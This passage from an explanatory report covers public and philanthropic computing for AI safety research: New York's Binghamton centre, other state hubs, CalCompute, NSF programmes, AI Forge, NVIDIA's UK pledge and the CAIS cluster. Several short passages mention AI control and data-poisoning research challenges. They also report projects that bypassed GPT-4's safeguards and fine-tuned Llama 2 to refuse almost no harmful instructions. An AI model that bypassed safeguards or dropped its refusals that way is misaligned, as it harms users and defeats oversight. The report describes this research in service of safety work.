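In 2024, Secunda, who studied at Binghamton, announced a $5 million donation to the university on condition that the state budget included Empire AI, Pipe Dream reported. On 21 January 2026, Hochul announced a $30 million gift from a group of donors Secunda led. It is the largest academic gift in Binghamton's history, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026).

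The $30 million is for operations, which Binghamton University defines as the centre's leadership, faculty researchers and research activities. Assuming, for illustration, that one researcher costs $250,000 a year with support staff and overheads, the gift covers 120 researcher-years. That would pay for 12 people for ten years, or 80 people for 18 months. So the gift can support a mid-sized research group, but it can hardly be the main source of salaries for the more than 80 scientists the state now counts.

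The second part, $25 million for buildings and equipment, is less certain. In January and again in August, the governor's office described it as an investment by SUNY. Binghamton's FAQ calls it "proposed" money from the governor and the legislature, and adds that the university is still seeking state funds for a permanent building. Later coverage often combines the two sums. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for example, reports $55 million "in donations and capital". None of these accounts cites an appropriation, the legislature's formal permission to spend. SUNY could also pay from capital funds it already has, but until a budget line or contract confirms the funding, the $25 million is better treated as promised than as available.

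The planned building would need more than $25 million. Pipe Dream's *New AI Center proposed to be built on parking lot* reports that university officials have proposed a site opposite the main library, with five floors and 150,000 square feet, including a large dining area. At that size, $25 million comes to $167 per square foot, far below the usual cost of a university research building. The university plans to build in three phases. In the meantime, the centre is to use an office building that the university has bought on Vestal Parkway.

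### From a campus centre to a statewide network

The plan for the centre changed considerably during 2026. In January, SUNY and Binghamton planned to begin a national search immediately for its leaders and affiliated faculty. By the time Hochul launched the centre on 10 November, it had become a statewide network whose scientists stay at their own institutions. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* still lists recruiting talent to Binghamton among the centre's main purposes.

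Both of the centre's interim directors have other jobs. Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York City, and Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research. A network was probably the only way to assemble so many specialists in ten months, but this arrangement makes it unclear how much time they will give the centre and how many of them would have done the same research without it.

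Wing also sits on Empire AI's board, which Secunda chairs. Secunda also led the centre's donors. These connections should help the centre get computing time, but they also mean that people with an interest in the centre help govern a hub that has to share its machines among many other users.

The centre's tasks grew as well. In January, the governor's office described the centre's work as foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. In November, the office added a programme to test frontier models. According to Spangler's (2026) summary of the announcement, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, the centre will test frontier systems independently, do research and train safety experts. CBS News reports that the tests will examine whether a system is safe and secure, whether people can manipulate it, and whether it can produce dangerous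 results or compromise privacy.

*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* lists several fields in which the state plans to recruit nationally. Some correspond closely to the four kinds of safety research described earlier. The work on how models function is interpretability, and the work on complex systems that act on their own would include AI control. Formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) could also help with control, for example by proving that a sandbox has no way out. Other fields, such as hardware security and the mathematical limits of AI, need different skills and may need few GPUs. The centre will also pursue applications in medicine and infrastructure, so even at a safety centre some of the computing may go to other work.

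### Who will use the results

The centre is to develop tools, measurements and standards for researchers and policymakers. At the state's request, it will also work with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services and implements the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. From then on, large developers must publish frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the centre will help DIGIT review them, as The Paypers reported.

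Reviewing a company's framework means judging whether its planned tests and safeguards would catch the dangers they are meant for, which takes expert time but little computing. Testing whether the model behaves as promised requires access to it and can take thousands of runs. Engadget considers it a possible gap that the centre can study only what companies disclose. Empire AI's GPUs will therefore help with only part of what the state wants, mainly testing open-weight models and developing new methods.

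The reported plans give the centre no power to fine a developer or stop a release, although Hochul presented it as a way to hold companies accountable. Enforcement stays with the state, which may help the centre because companies may cooperate more readily with researchers than with a regulator. But if DIGIT ignores the centre's advice, the centre can do little except publish.

### "First in the nation"

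Hochul's office has repeatedly called the centre a first, but in different terms. In January, the office called it the first independent AI research centre at any public university in the United States. In August, it dropped the word "public" and called the centre the first independent university AI research centre in the country. In November, News 12 Westchester's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reported Hochul's claim as "the nation's first statewide AI research institute". Binghamton University more cautiously describes it as "one of the nation's first centers" for ethical AI research.

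The January and August claims are wrong on any ordinary reading. The University of California, Berkeley, a public university, has had an AI safety centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, since 2016. The claims could be true only under a special definition of "independent", which the governor's office did not give.

Engadget's claim that the centre is the first state-run testing programme for AI is stronger. Maryland passed a law earlier in 2026 that provides for a laboratory in its public university system where state agencies can have AI tools tested before using them, according to *Responsible AI, Education and Workforce Readiness*. New York, by contrast, plans to test the most advanced models, regardless of who uses them. It may well be the first state with such a programme, although "state-run" is a loose description of a university centre that depends heavily on a private gift.

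### What exists so far

The centre launched with two interim directors, a list of more than 80 scientists, a $30 million commitment, and a partner with a working computer. It did not yet have a permanent building and still had much of its recruiting to do.

Its research agenda was also still taking shape. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* announced an invitation-only meeting on 12–14 November, funded by the centre, Secunda and the state, to "lay the groundwork" for research collaboration and training. The university's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* lists four items: two announcements of the January gift, the November launch, and a conference of experts to "sharpen focus". None of the titles mentions a completed test of an AI model.

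## Other state hubs and the national programmes that join them

New York has a shared compute hub, and New Jersey, Utah, Texas, Alabama and Florida have one or are building one. California has passed a law about one, and the federal government has begun to support and connect such hubs. A safety researcher needs to know who pays for each hub, who runs its machines, who may use them, and whether safety research is among its purposes.

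### Who pays for the hubs and who runs them

State money is often only part of the total. Governor Mikie Sherrill launched the New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative in October 2026 with more than $125 million, of which the state is providing $25 million, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Launches NJ Supercomputer Initiative to Drive Innovation* (2026). The state's share is about a fifth, compared with about 70% in New York. Chris Malachowsky, who co-founded the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Melody Malachowsky are personally giving $75 million. SHI International, an IT company, is investing $25 million and will also help design, host and run the machine. The eight participating research institutions, including Princeton and Rutgers, also plan to contribute every year.

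The University of Alabama expects to open a $96 million computing centre in early 2027, with nearly half the money coming from the federal government. Blevins reports in *The University of Alabama's new supercomputing center will support research across Alabama* that $46 million comes from the state, $44.55 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and $5.45 million from the university's reserves.

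Utah's hub is much smaller. The legislature approved $15 million in 2026 for a machine that the University of Utah manages, according to the university's *State-backed AI supercomputer set to expand research capacity across Utah this summer*. Empire AI's Beta cost $40 million and has 288 GPUs, so at the same price per GPU Utah's money would buy about 108, roughly as many as Alpha had. This estimate is crude because Utah may have chosen other chips or added other funds. The $15 million is a one-time payment, so the university will have to find other money to replace the machine when it becomes outdated.

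Texas pays for a platform called IGNITE at the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station, the university's engineering research agency. Dell is designing and building the platform and will support its operation. Dell plans to install it in a commercial data centre in Dallas owned by Equinix.

At the University of Texas at Austin, state money supplements a large federal investment. The legislature appropriated $20 million for part of the university's AI infrastructure, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025). The university has also acquired more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, the type that Beta uses and about 14 times as many as Beta has. It planned to install them in Horizon, an NSF-funded academic supercomputer that was due to start in 2026.

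### What "shared" means

A researcher's right to use a hub usually depends on who employs them, and sometimes on what they want to use it for. The rules in the University of Florida's *Other Universities* let faculty at Florida's state universities use its HiPerGator supercomputer for both research and teaching. Universities in the Southeastern Conference, an athletics league, may use it only for teaching. A professor at the University of Georgia could therefore use HiPerGator to teach a course on AI safety but not to run a safety experiment.

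The table compares four other hubs, the planned CalCompute in California, and Nexus, a national machine at Georgia Tech.

| Hub | Main payer | Run by | Who may use it | Uses named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Private donors | SHI International | Researchers, students, businesses and other organisations in the state | Cancer research, flood-risk maps |
| Utah (Redtail) | State | University of Utah | Academics, educators, government and industry in the state | Education, workforce training, government services |
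| Texas A&M (IGNITE) | State | Texas A&M's engineering agency, with Dell | Researchers, students and outside collaborators | National security, materials, robotics, language models |
| Alabama | State and federal government | University of Alabama | The university's system, with openings for others in the state | Water, materials, health, national security |
| Georgia Tech (Nexus) | Federal government | Georgia Tech | Researchers nationwide | Drug discovery, neuroscience, energy, robotics |
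| California (CalCompute) | Undecided | University of California, if possible | Undecided | Safe AI, among other aims |

New Jersey's hub is open to "other organisations", which could help the many safety researchers who work at non-profits, but it is also open to businesses, which will compete with them for the same GPUs. IGNITE admits outside collaborators, a term that suggests a joint project with someone at Texas A&M, so a group that wanted to work independently might not get access.

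Nexus offers outside researchers the clearest route to computing time. At least 90% of its capacity goes to the national science and engineering community through peer-reviewed applications, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. NSF put $20 million into the machine, which helps explain why it serves the whole country rather than one state. Georgia Tech designed it to combine ordinary supercomputing with cloud services so that projects can run longer (Georgia Tech, 2026). That could suit AI control experiments, in which agents may work for many hours, though the university did not mention this use.

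In Utah, the legislature paid for the shared computers, but the university decides who gets time on them. Gayton, in *University of Utah retains operational sovereignty as Redtail expands research access*, calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning that a university keeps authority over how to allocate, manage and secure shared computers. This protects research from political interference, but legislators who want some of the time to go to safety research would have to make that a condition of the money or persuade the university later.

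CalCompute is the only one of the six with safe AI among its stated aims. The others could accept safety projects, as Empire AI has, but their public descriptions don't give safety researchers priority for computing time. IGNITE's security measures protect the hub's data and are unrelated to research on the security of AI models. It uses what Dell calls zero-trust controls, which check every access request, even from inside the network, and keep confidential defence work separate from other projects on the same machine.

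### California's law on CalCompute

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed CalCompute in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener included CalCompute again in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the consortium that designs CalCompute is to have 14 unpaid members: four from universities and national laboratories, four experts in technology and AI, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. They must write a framework for CalCompute, which the state's Government Operations Agency is to send to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The consortium then dissolves. Its report must cover:

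- the computing that California already has;
- what CalCompute would cost and who might pay;
- how to govern it and choose its users and projects;
- what staff it needs, including the role of existing public employees;
- any proposed partnerships with companies.

The law requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which seems to rule out simply renting time from a cloud company. It does not specify who the owner must be. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

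CalCompute's mandate mentions safety only in the phrase that it is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law requires it to do this, at a minimum, by fostering research and innovation that benefit the public and by widening access to computing. A hub that served only medical researchers and startups could meet both requirements. The final law still reserves no computing time for safety research and no seat for a safety researcher, though someone with that background could fill one of the technical seats.

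SB 53 requires safety protocols from the largest developers and makes all frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unlike the Binghamton centre, CalCompute has no part in checking what companies submit. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so researchers using CalCompute could expect to see only the anonymised summaries that the state must publish each year from 2027.

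SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This helps put the size of public hubs in perspective. Suppose a Blackwell GPU does 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible round number for a large training job. The 4,000 GPUs for Horizon would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4,000 × 10^15) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Beta's 288 GPUs would take about 11 years to produce a model that the law covers. Even Horizon would take most of a year, running nothing else.

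SB 53's provisions on CalCompute take effect only once money is appropriated for them, and the bill did not appropriate any. In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that the consortium still had no members because appointments had to wait for an appropriation. In late July, the group was still trying to build support in the legislature for funding, which suggests, but does not prove, that the 2026–27 state budget did not provide it. If the provisions are still inactive, so is the duty to report, and the state will break no law by missing the January deadline.

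Without waiting for the state, the coalition is writing its own report under the name CalCompute and plans to deliver it to the legislature by the same date. Its fundraising appeal describes this as the report SB 53 calls for, but the law requires that report to come from the consortium, through the agency. The coalition asked donors for $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 for compute. It would use the compute partly to test open-weight models and study how people could misuse them, so safety is a clearer part of this small private project than of the state's instructions. Neither the state nor the appointed members would have to use the coalition's findings.

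### Federal money for staff, not machines

California's law apparently has no funding. NSF's new programme is for states and regions that already have the money for computers or can raise it. Its call for proposals, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (NSF 26-513, 2026), offers about $100 million. NSF expects to make about ten awards, typically of $4–12 million over five years.

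NSF will not pay for computers, software, storage or cloud services. Each hub's consortium must raise that money from universities, state or local governments, companies and philanthropists. The consortium must already have the computing or be acquiring it, and must document its partners' commitments for the full five years, for example with letters or vendors' quotes. Utah's one-time grant would not by itself show who will keep a machine useful until the early 2030s.

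The federal money pays for consortium coordination, system administrators, engineers, specialists who help scientists adapt their work to AI, and faculty training. If NSF spends $100 million on ten hubs, each gets an average of $2 million a year. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per person, that pays for ten specialists if the hub spends nothing on courses or coordination. Skilled staff are often scarcer than GPUs, so spending on people and training may well be a better use of a small federal budget than buying a few more machines. But NSF may reserve the right to end awards early, which would make these jobs less secure.

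This design makes it easy for states with rich donors or a budget surplus to qualify, but states with the least computing must raise the most new money first. NSF accepts proposals for planning grants, which could help a weaker state organise a consortium but would not pay for its computers.

NSF's demands on access are fairly general. Applicants must:

- explain how the hub will serve institutions of different types and sizes, including small ones and community colleges;
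- describe how members will request and receive computing time;
- plan how to add institutions and users over time;
- set up a governing body and specify how it will make decisions.

Reviewers will consider whether these plans reach a wide range of institutions, but NSF sets no minimum share for researchers outside the consortium and no common procedure for awarding time. A hub could meet the requirements by serving many colleges in its own state and no one elsewhere. By contrast, NSF helped pay for Nexus, and at least 90% of that machine's capacity is for national use. NSF has much less reason to insist on national access to machines that others bought.

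NSF wants the programme to widen access to compute, speed up scientific discovery with AI, and train a workforce that can use AI in science. Safety research is not among these goals or the programme's measures of success. Most of the work uses AI as a tool rather than studying AI itself, as safety research does. A consortium could still support safety research as well, since NSF leaves the choice of projects largely to the hubs.

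NSF will make only one award per state or multi-state region and will review only one proposal that includes a given university. These limits matter because universities have begun to form groups across state lines. On 8 October 2026, the White House announced the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, in which 15 universities from 10 states plan to build and share large computers. "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". The University of Kentucky's president put the members' existing investments at $1 billion (Gregory, 2026, *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*). It is unclear how much of that bought machines that other members can use.

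If the Southeast consortium won one award at the top of the typical range, it would have $12 million over five years for ten states, or $1.2 million per state. A state that applied alone could seek the full $12 million. NSF intends to give larger awards to hubs that serve more people, but its typical range still gives states a reason to apply separately, even where one large machine would serve the region better.

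The White House announced a hub for five universities in North and South Carolina on the same day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. Georgia, its universities and industry partners announced a $1 billion investment in scientific computing and training. In Pennsylvania, seven universities are working with the state government and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center to share computing for AI and quantum research and to find commercial uses for both technologies, according to GovTech's *Pa. Colleges Pool Supercomputing Resources for AI, Quantum Research*.

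Companies play a large part in these plans. NSF lists NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Dell and the Secunda Innovation Fund among the organisations that intend to support participants. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, expects the hubs to resemble its 2020 partnership with Malachowsky and the University of Florida, which gave all of Florida's public universities access to AI computing. Empire AI, which combines state money, private gifts and university members, is an equally close precedent. An NVIDIA founder helped pay for the hub in both Florida and New Jersey.

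The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026. Outside experts will normally review them, so NSF is unlikely to name the winners before 2027. Later rounds are to follow every November.

### How the hubs connect to NAIRR

NSF launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It gives researchers and educators access to computing, data, models and software that federal agencies and companies provide. More than 25 private partners have taken part, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NAIRR is closer to an exchange than to a single supercomputer, so what it can offer depends on what its partners contribute.

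On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead NAIRR's new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin, which also hosts Horizon. The operations centre will coordinate the providers, run the national website where researchers access the providers' resources, and train and support users. MeriTalk reports that the centre will also work with the state hubs and with two NSF programmes that make scientific data easier to use.

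Hubs that win an NSF award must budget for a representative to attend NAIRR's annual meeting, and NSF expects them to share resources and experience with NAIRR. NSF also encourages, but does not require, hubs with their own machines to join national networks such as the National Research Platform, which the University of California San Diego also leads. A hub that joins could send jobs elsewhere when its machines are full and let others use them when they are idle. If the hub agreed to share, researchers in other states might then be able to use its machines without belonging to its consortium.

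How much this helps depends on whether the hubs are busy at the same time. Let σ be the standard deviation of demand at one hub, a measure of how far demand swings around its average, and let ρ be the correlation between the swings at any two hubs. If n similar hubs share their machines completely, the standard deviation of average demand per hub is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

With ten hubs and unrelated demand (ρ = 0), this comes to 0.32σ, so a hub that keeps spare capacity in proportion to the swings needs about two-thirds less of it. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.74σ and the reduction is about a quarter. If demand rises and falls together everywhere (ρ = 1), there is no reduction. Conference deadlines raise the correlation between hubs in different states, as they do between groups at one hub, and users from other sciences lower it.

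NSF's hubs also support the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in science that, like NAIRR, has computing to distribute. In October, 11 companies pledged it $2.4 billion in computing credits and software. The Vanguard USA lists $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The total is about 24 times the budget of the hubs programme, but the White House did not explain how the value was calculated or over how many years the companies will provide the services. The credits are meant for scientific work at more than 15 federal agencies, so state hubs can't count on them to replace machines of their own.

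NAIRR also lacks a permanent legal basis. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it in law, but Congress had not passed the bill when NSF announced the operations centre.

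## Computing set aside for safety research

On a general hub, a safety project competes for computing time with projects in medicine, energy and every other field. Some funders avoid this by paying for compute that only safety research may use. So far they have done so through a federal programme, a company's donation, a charity's cluster and a grant to a single laboratory. Of these, only the federal programme, AI Forge, also pays researchers' salaries.

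### AI Forge: research contracts with compute attached

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge, working closely with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models. The White House had called for such a programme in its AI Action Plan. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems the programme should address. On 1 June, DARPA published the resulting 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. It plans to revisit them every six months.

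The challenges are broad questions, not specifications. These three, one from each area, give an idea of what DARPA wants:

- Interpretability: when an AI system fails only after a long series of steps, how can people find the cause without access to the model's internals?
- AI control: how can a sandbox contain an agent without slowing it down too much? Approving every action in advance takes time, so DARPA suggests doing this only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest later or by sampling.
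- Adversarial robustness: how can developers limit the effect of poisoned training data when they cannot check all of it? A small, fixed number of bad files can be enough, even in a very large collection.

Answering such questions can take a lot of computing. Suppose an agent fails at the end of a 200-step run. A simple way to look for the cause is to change one step, let the agent continue from there, and see whether it still fails. Testing each step 20 times this way takes 4,000 partial runs, which use about as much computing as 2,000 full runs.

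Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum through which universities compete for projects. According to AI Forge's website, the steps are:

1. A university expresses interest in joining the forum.
2. Riverside Research sends members a call for proposals. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
3. The programme's Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to a Pitch Day.
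4. The teams present their projects, and the council selects the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the project runs for 12 months.
6. The teams demonstrate their results to the council.

A university with several strong safety groups therefore has to choose between them before the council sees their ideas. Researchers who are not chosen can still join another university's team. It is unclear who sits on the council, but 11 of AI Forge's 13 government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies, so the council will probably give their needs a lot of weight.

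DARPA had spoken of projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first round capped them at $1.5 million. At $250,000 per researcher-year, the figure assumed earlier for the Binghamton centre, that pays for six researchers for a year. Teams also receive cloud computing or model credits in addition to this money. They estimate and justify the amount they need, and there is no fixed limit per project. AI Forge could therefore ease shortages of both skilled staff and GPUs, but only for a year, which is much shorter than a doctorate.

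The conditions exclude some people who do safety research. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and national laboratories cannot take part at all. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and every other foreign participant needs approval before the pitch. This approval requirement could slow many computer science groups, which rely heavily on students from abroad. However, AI Forge expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so safety researchers elsewhere should be able to build on them.

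In late August 2026, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions, including Binghamton, Columbia and Cornell. It had no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes. The first call for abstracts seems to have closed by then, and further calls are due about every six months.

### NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers

The largest of the four commitments is British. On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA promised computing resources worth $50 million a year for five years, as reported in CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. NVIDIA intends all of it for research on the safety and security of agents. Most is for the wider British research community, and a share of unspecified size will support work at three universities:

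- Oxford leads the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which develops AI systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people.
- University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), which explores new open-source designs for AI and ways to make its development more accessible.
- Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics.

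Going by these descriptions, neither BOLD nor SOFAIR is mainly a safety laboratory. Jakob Foerster, BOLD's founding director, wants to build governance into AI systems from the start instead of adding safety afterwards. But much of the two laboratories' work could also produce more capable AI, so someone will have to decide which of their experiments qualify for computing set aside for safety research.

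NVIDIA did not announce who that will be. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, would be an obvious candidate, but NVIDIA gave it no role in the announcement. NVIDIA will pay for time at British cloud companies in its partner network, but has not yet agreed on the providers, technical design or commercial terms. The planned research covers secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. Some of it will use NVIDIA's own software, which affects how independent the work can be.

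The dollar value also doesn't determine how much computing researchers will get. The earlier comparison of owning and renting used a 2024 Amazon price that comes to about $16,000 a year for one A100. At that price, $50 million pays for roughly 3,100 A100s running all year. If NVIDIA values its donation at twice that price, researchers get half as many. Newer chips would cost more each but do more work.

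### A charity's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs a much smaller scheme. Its Compute Cluster offers safety researchers free use of 256 A100 GPUs and help from a dedicated support team. It opened in February 2023, more than a year before New York funded Empire AI. By November 2023, about 200 people were using it for 63 projects and had produced 32 papers.

The Center uses Oracle's cloud instead of running its own data centre, and its cluster has 32 nodes with eight GPUs each, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Renting 256 GPUs at the Amazon price would cost about $4.2 million a year, although the Center may well pay Oracle less. The network between the nodes is fast enough for large jobs, and the GPUs have 20,480 GB of memory in total, enough to fully fine-tune a trillion-parameter model if most other users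 waited.

Its users have included professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and KAIST in South Korea. One team found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another, on a budget of a few hundred dollars, retrained Meta's open-weight Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. At the Amazon price, $300 buys about 160 GPU-hours. Even with many failed attempts, such an experiment needs little computing by any hub's standards.

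In a 2023 survey of users, 70% of the laboratories that responded said their project would be impossible in its current scope without the cluster, and the rest said it sped up their work significantly (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28*). The respondents had an interest in keeping their free compute, so the result is at best suggestive.

Access has since narrowed. In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* carried a notice that the Center was not accepting applications. By September 2025, it was accepting new outside applicants only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The cluster still seems to be in use. As of July 2026, the head of a research group had to contact an administrator to get access, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*.

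### A grant to one laboratory

The simplest arrangement is to give a research group money for compute and let it manage the rest. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). Steinhardt, his graduate students and others affiliated with Berkeley are to use the compute for safety research.

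The grant is for "purchasing compute", which could mean buying machines or renting them. If the laboratory rents at the 2024 Amazon price, it gets about 53 A100s for three years, or about 465,000 GPU-hours a year. Pythia-1B estimates by Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that an H100 trains about 2.25 times as fast as an A100, so this is equivalent to roughly 207,000 H100-hours a year. An average project on Empire AI's Alpha, the state's first machine, could have had about 7,000, so the laboratory would get as much computing as about 30 such projects.

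Such a grant lets a group plan large experiments without asking a committee each time. But a young researcher at another university gets nothing from it, and the funder has to know in advance which laboratory will use the money well.

### Who decides what counts as safety

The four schemes differ greatly in size and in who controls the research. The GPU numbers for the NVIDIA pledge and the Berkeley grant are calculated at Amazon's 2024 price.

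| Scheme | A100s running all year | Duration | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | No fixed amount | 12 months per project | Governing Council |
| NVIDIA pledge | About 3,100 | Five years | Not announced |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 256 | Since 2023 | The Center's staff |
| Berkeley grant | About 53 | Three years | The laboratory |

Programs that reserve compute for safety research need a rule for which projects qualify, and existing rules conflict. The Center for AI Safety has the strictest rule. Its staff approve every project and reject work that improves general capabilities such as accuracy or reasoning. They also reject work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable, according to its *New Project Approval Form*. This rule addresses the worry that shared GPUs will speed up capabilities research.

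AI Forge has no such rule. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, expects it to "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. One of its challenges concerns models that keep learning from new data while in use. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make such learning secure. The Center's staff might well reject a project like this as capabilities research. Someone who suspects that the military should not use such models at all would have trouble studying that question under DARPA's challenge.

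Even under a strict rule, computing reserved for safety research can support work that many people would not call safety research. The papers that the Center for AI Safety lists as supported by its cluster include one on detecting malware on Android phones and another on finding weaknesses in ordinary software. Both papers use AI as a security tool rather than study whether AI systems are themselves safe. The Center considers topics outside its usual list if applicants can justify the benefit for AI safety, so these projects may have followed its rules.

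Reviewers at a general hub don't need to decide whether a project counts as safety research, because they can judge it on whether it is good science, but safety projects then have no protected share of the computing. The NAIRR Pilot took a middle course in its first call for proposals, which was open to American researchers and educators generally but emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". An emphasis like this does not exclude good projects that reviewers misclassify, but it is weaker than a reservation because the organisers can drop it in the next call.

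### Idle machines and full queues

A separate machine for safety research loses some of the savings from sharing. In the earlier example, 20 groups each needed 32 GPUs a tenth of the time, and a pool of 160 GPUs met all demand 98.9% of the time. Suppose five of the groups do safety research and get their own machine. If their needs are independent, the probability that at most two of the five want GPUs at once is:

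0.9^5 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4 + 10 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^3 ≈ 0.991

They therefore need 64 GPUs for about the same reliability as before, and the other 15 groups need 128. The total is 192 GPUs, or 20% more hardware for the same research.

Conference deadlines worsen the drawbacks of keeping safety computing separate. If each safety group needs its GPUs 55% of the time in the weeks before a deadline and 5% otherwise, as in the earlier example, an average of 8 of the 64 GPUs are busy in normal weeks. In deadline weeks, the machine meets all demand 41% of the time. The Center for AI Safety has this problem. It warns users that they may be unable to reserve GPUs in the weeks before major machine-learning conference deadlines, and it schedules its project reviews for just after them.

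A shared machine that gives priority to safety jobs would work better. The original 160 GPUs are enough to run jobs from all five safety groups at once, if the other 15 groups agree to wait in deadline weeks. In return, those groups could use the machine when the safety groups don't need it. The hub would still have to decide what counts as safety research, but a project it wrongly excluded would lose only its priority and could still use the machine.

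The Center cited limited capacity when it closed applications, which suggests that shortage has been a bigger problem than idleness on its cluster. NVIDIA's pledge could instead provide more compute than researchers can use. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use about four GPUs, and 3,100 A100s would give four each to about 775 people year-round. Britain may not have that many researchers who work on the safety of agents and know how to use the GPUs. If so, some of the compute will go unused, or whoever allocates it will be tempted to define safety more broadly. NVIDIA could reduce this risk by letting researchers carry unused time over to later years, when the field may be larger.

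### When a sponsor leaves

Reserved compute usually depends on one sponsor's continued interest. An AI Forge project gets 12 months, and its team must compete again for more, possibly under a revised list of challenges. NVIDIA has promised five years but warns in the same release that the value and timing of its contribution may differ from what it expects. Schemes that rent machines are especially fragile because researchers lose access as soon as the payments stop. If Steinhardt's laboratory buys its own machines, it can keep using them after the grant ends in 2028, as long as Berkeley can house and maintain them.

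A sponsor can also change who gets access to a cluster without closing it. In September 2025, a safety researcher without a grant from Schmidt Sciences could not apply to the Center's cluster as a new outside user. Researchers at a general hub face less of this risk because it usually has several funders, as Empire AI does, and many users who would object if it closed. But safety research could still lose its computing time there if the people who allocate it come to prefer other fields.

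A written rule reserving a share of computing for safety projects would protect against that, and other users could have whatever went unused. Neither New York's 2024 plans nor California's law includes one. Even a tenth of Beta, about 29 GPUs, could do about as much training as the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster. This assumes that each GPU trains four times as fast as an H100, as Empire AI's figures imply, and that an H100 trains 2.25 times as fast as an A100.

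## How computing time is given to researchers

An allocation is a grant of computing time to a project. The word also refers to the process of deciding who gets one. A hub with plenty of GPUs can still be of little use to a safety researcher who isn't allowed to apply, or whose allocation comes months too late.

### One request, from application to running job

Columbia University belongs to Empire AI, so a research group there can apply to Empire AI for computing time, for example to measure how often an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters does something dangerous. According to Columbia's guide to Empire AI, only people with a full-time post that entitles them to lead research can submit a proposal, so a doctoral student needs a professor to apply on their behalf.

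The group then estimates how much computing it needs. To catch a one-in-1,000 failure reliably, it needs about 3,000 runs. Eight 80 GB GPUs can hold four copies of the model. If each run lasts 10 minutes, they finish in 125 hours:

8 GPUs × 125 hours = 1,000 GPU-hours

This is a cautious estimate, because one copy of a model can usually handle several runs at once. A short trial would give a better estimate.

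Hubs measure the same computing time in different units. On machines with eight GPUs per node, 1,000 GPU-hours are 125 node-hours. AMD's *Node-Hour Estimates*, a guide for applicants to the chipmaker's university cluster, multiplies node-hours by a charge factor for each type of node. One type of eight-GPU node has a factor of 1.4, so a request for 125 node-hours becomes 175.

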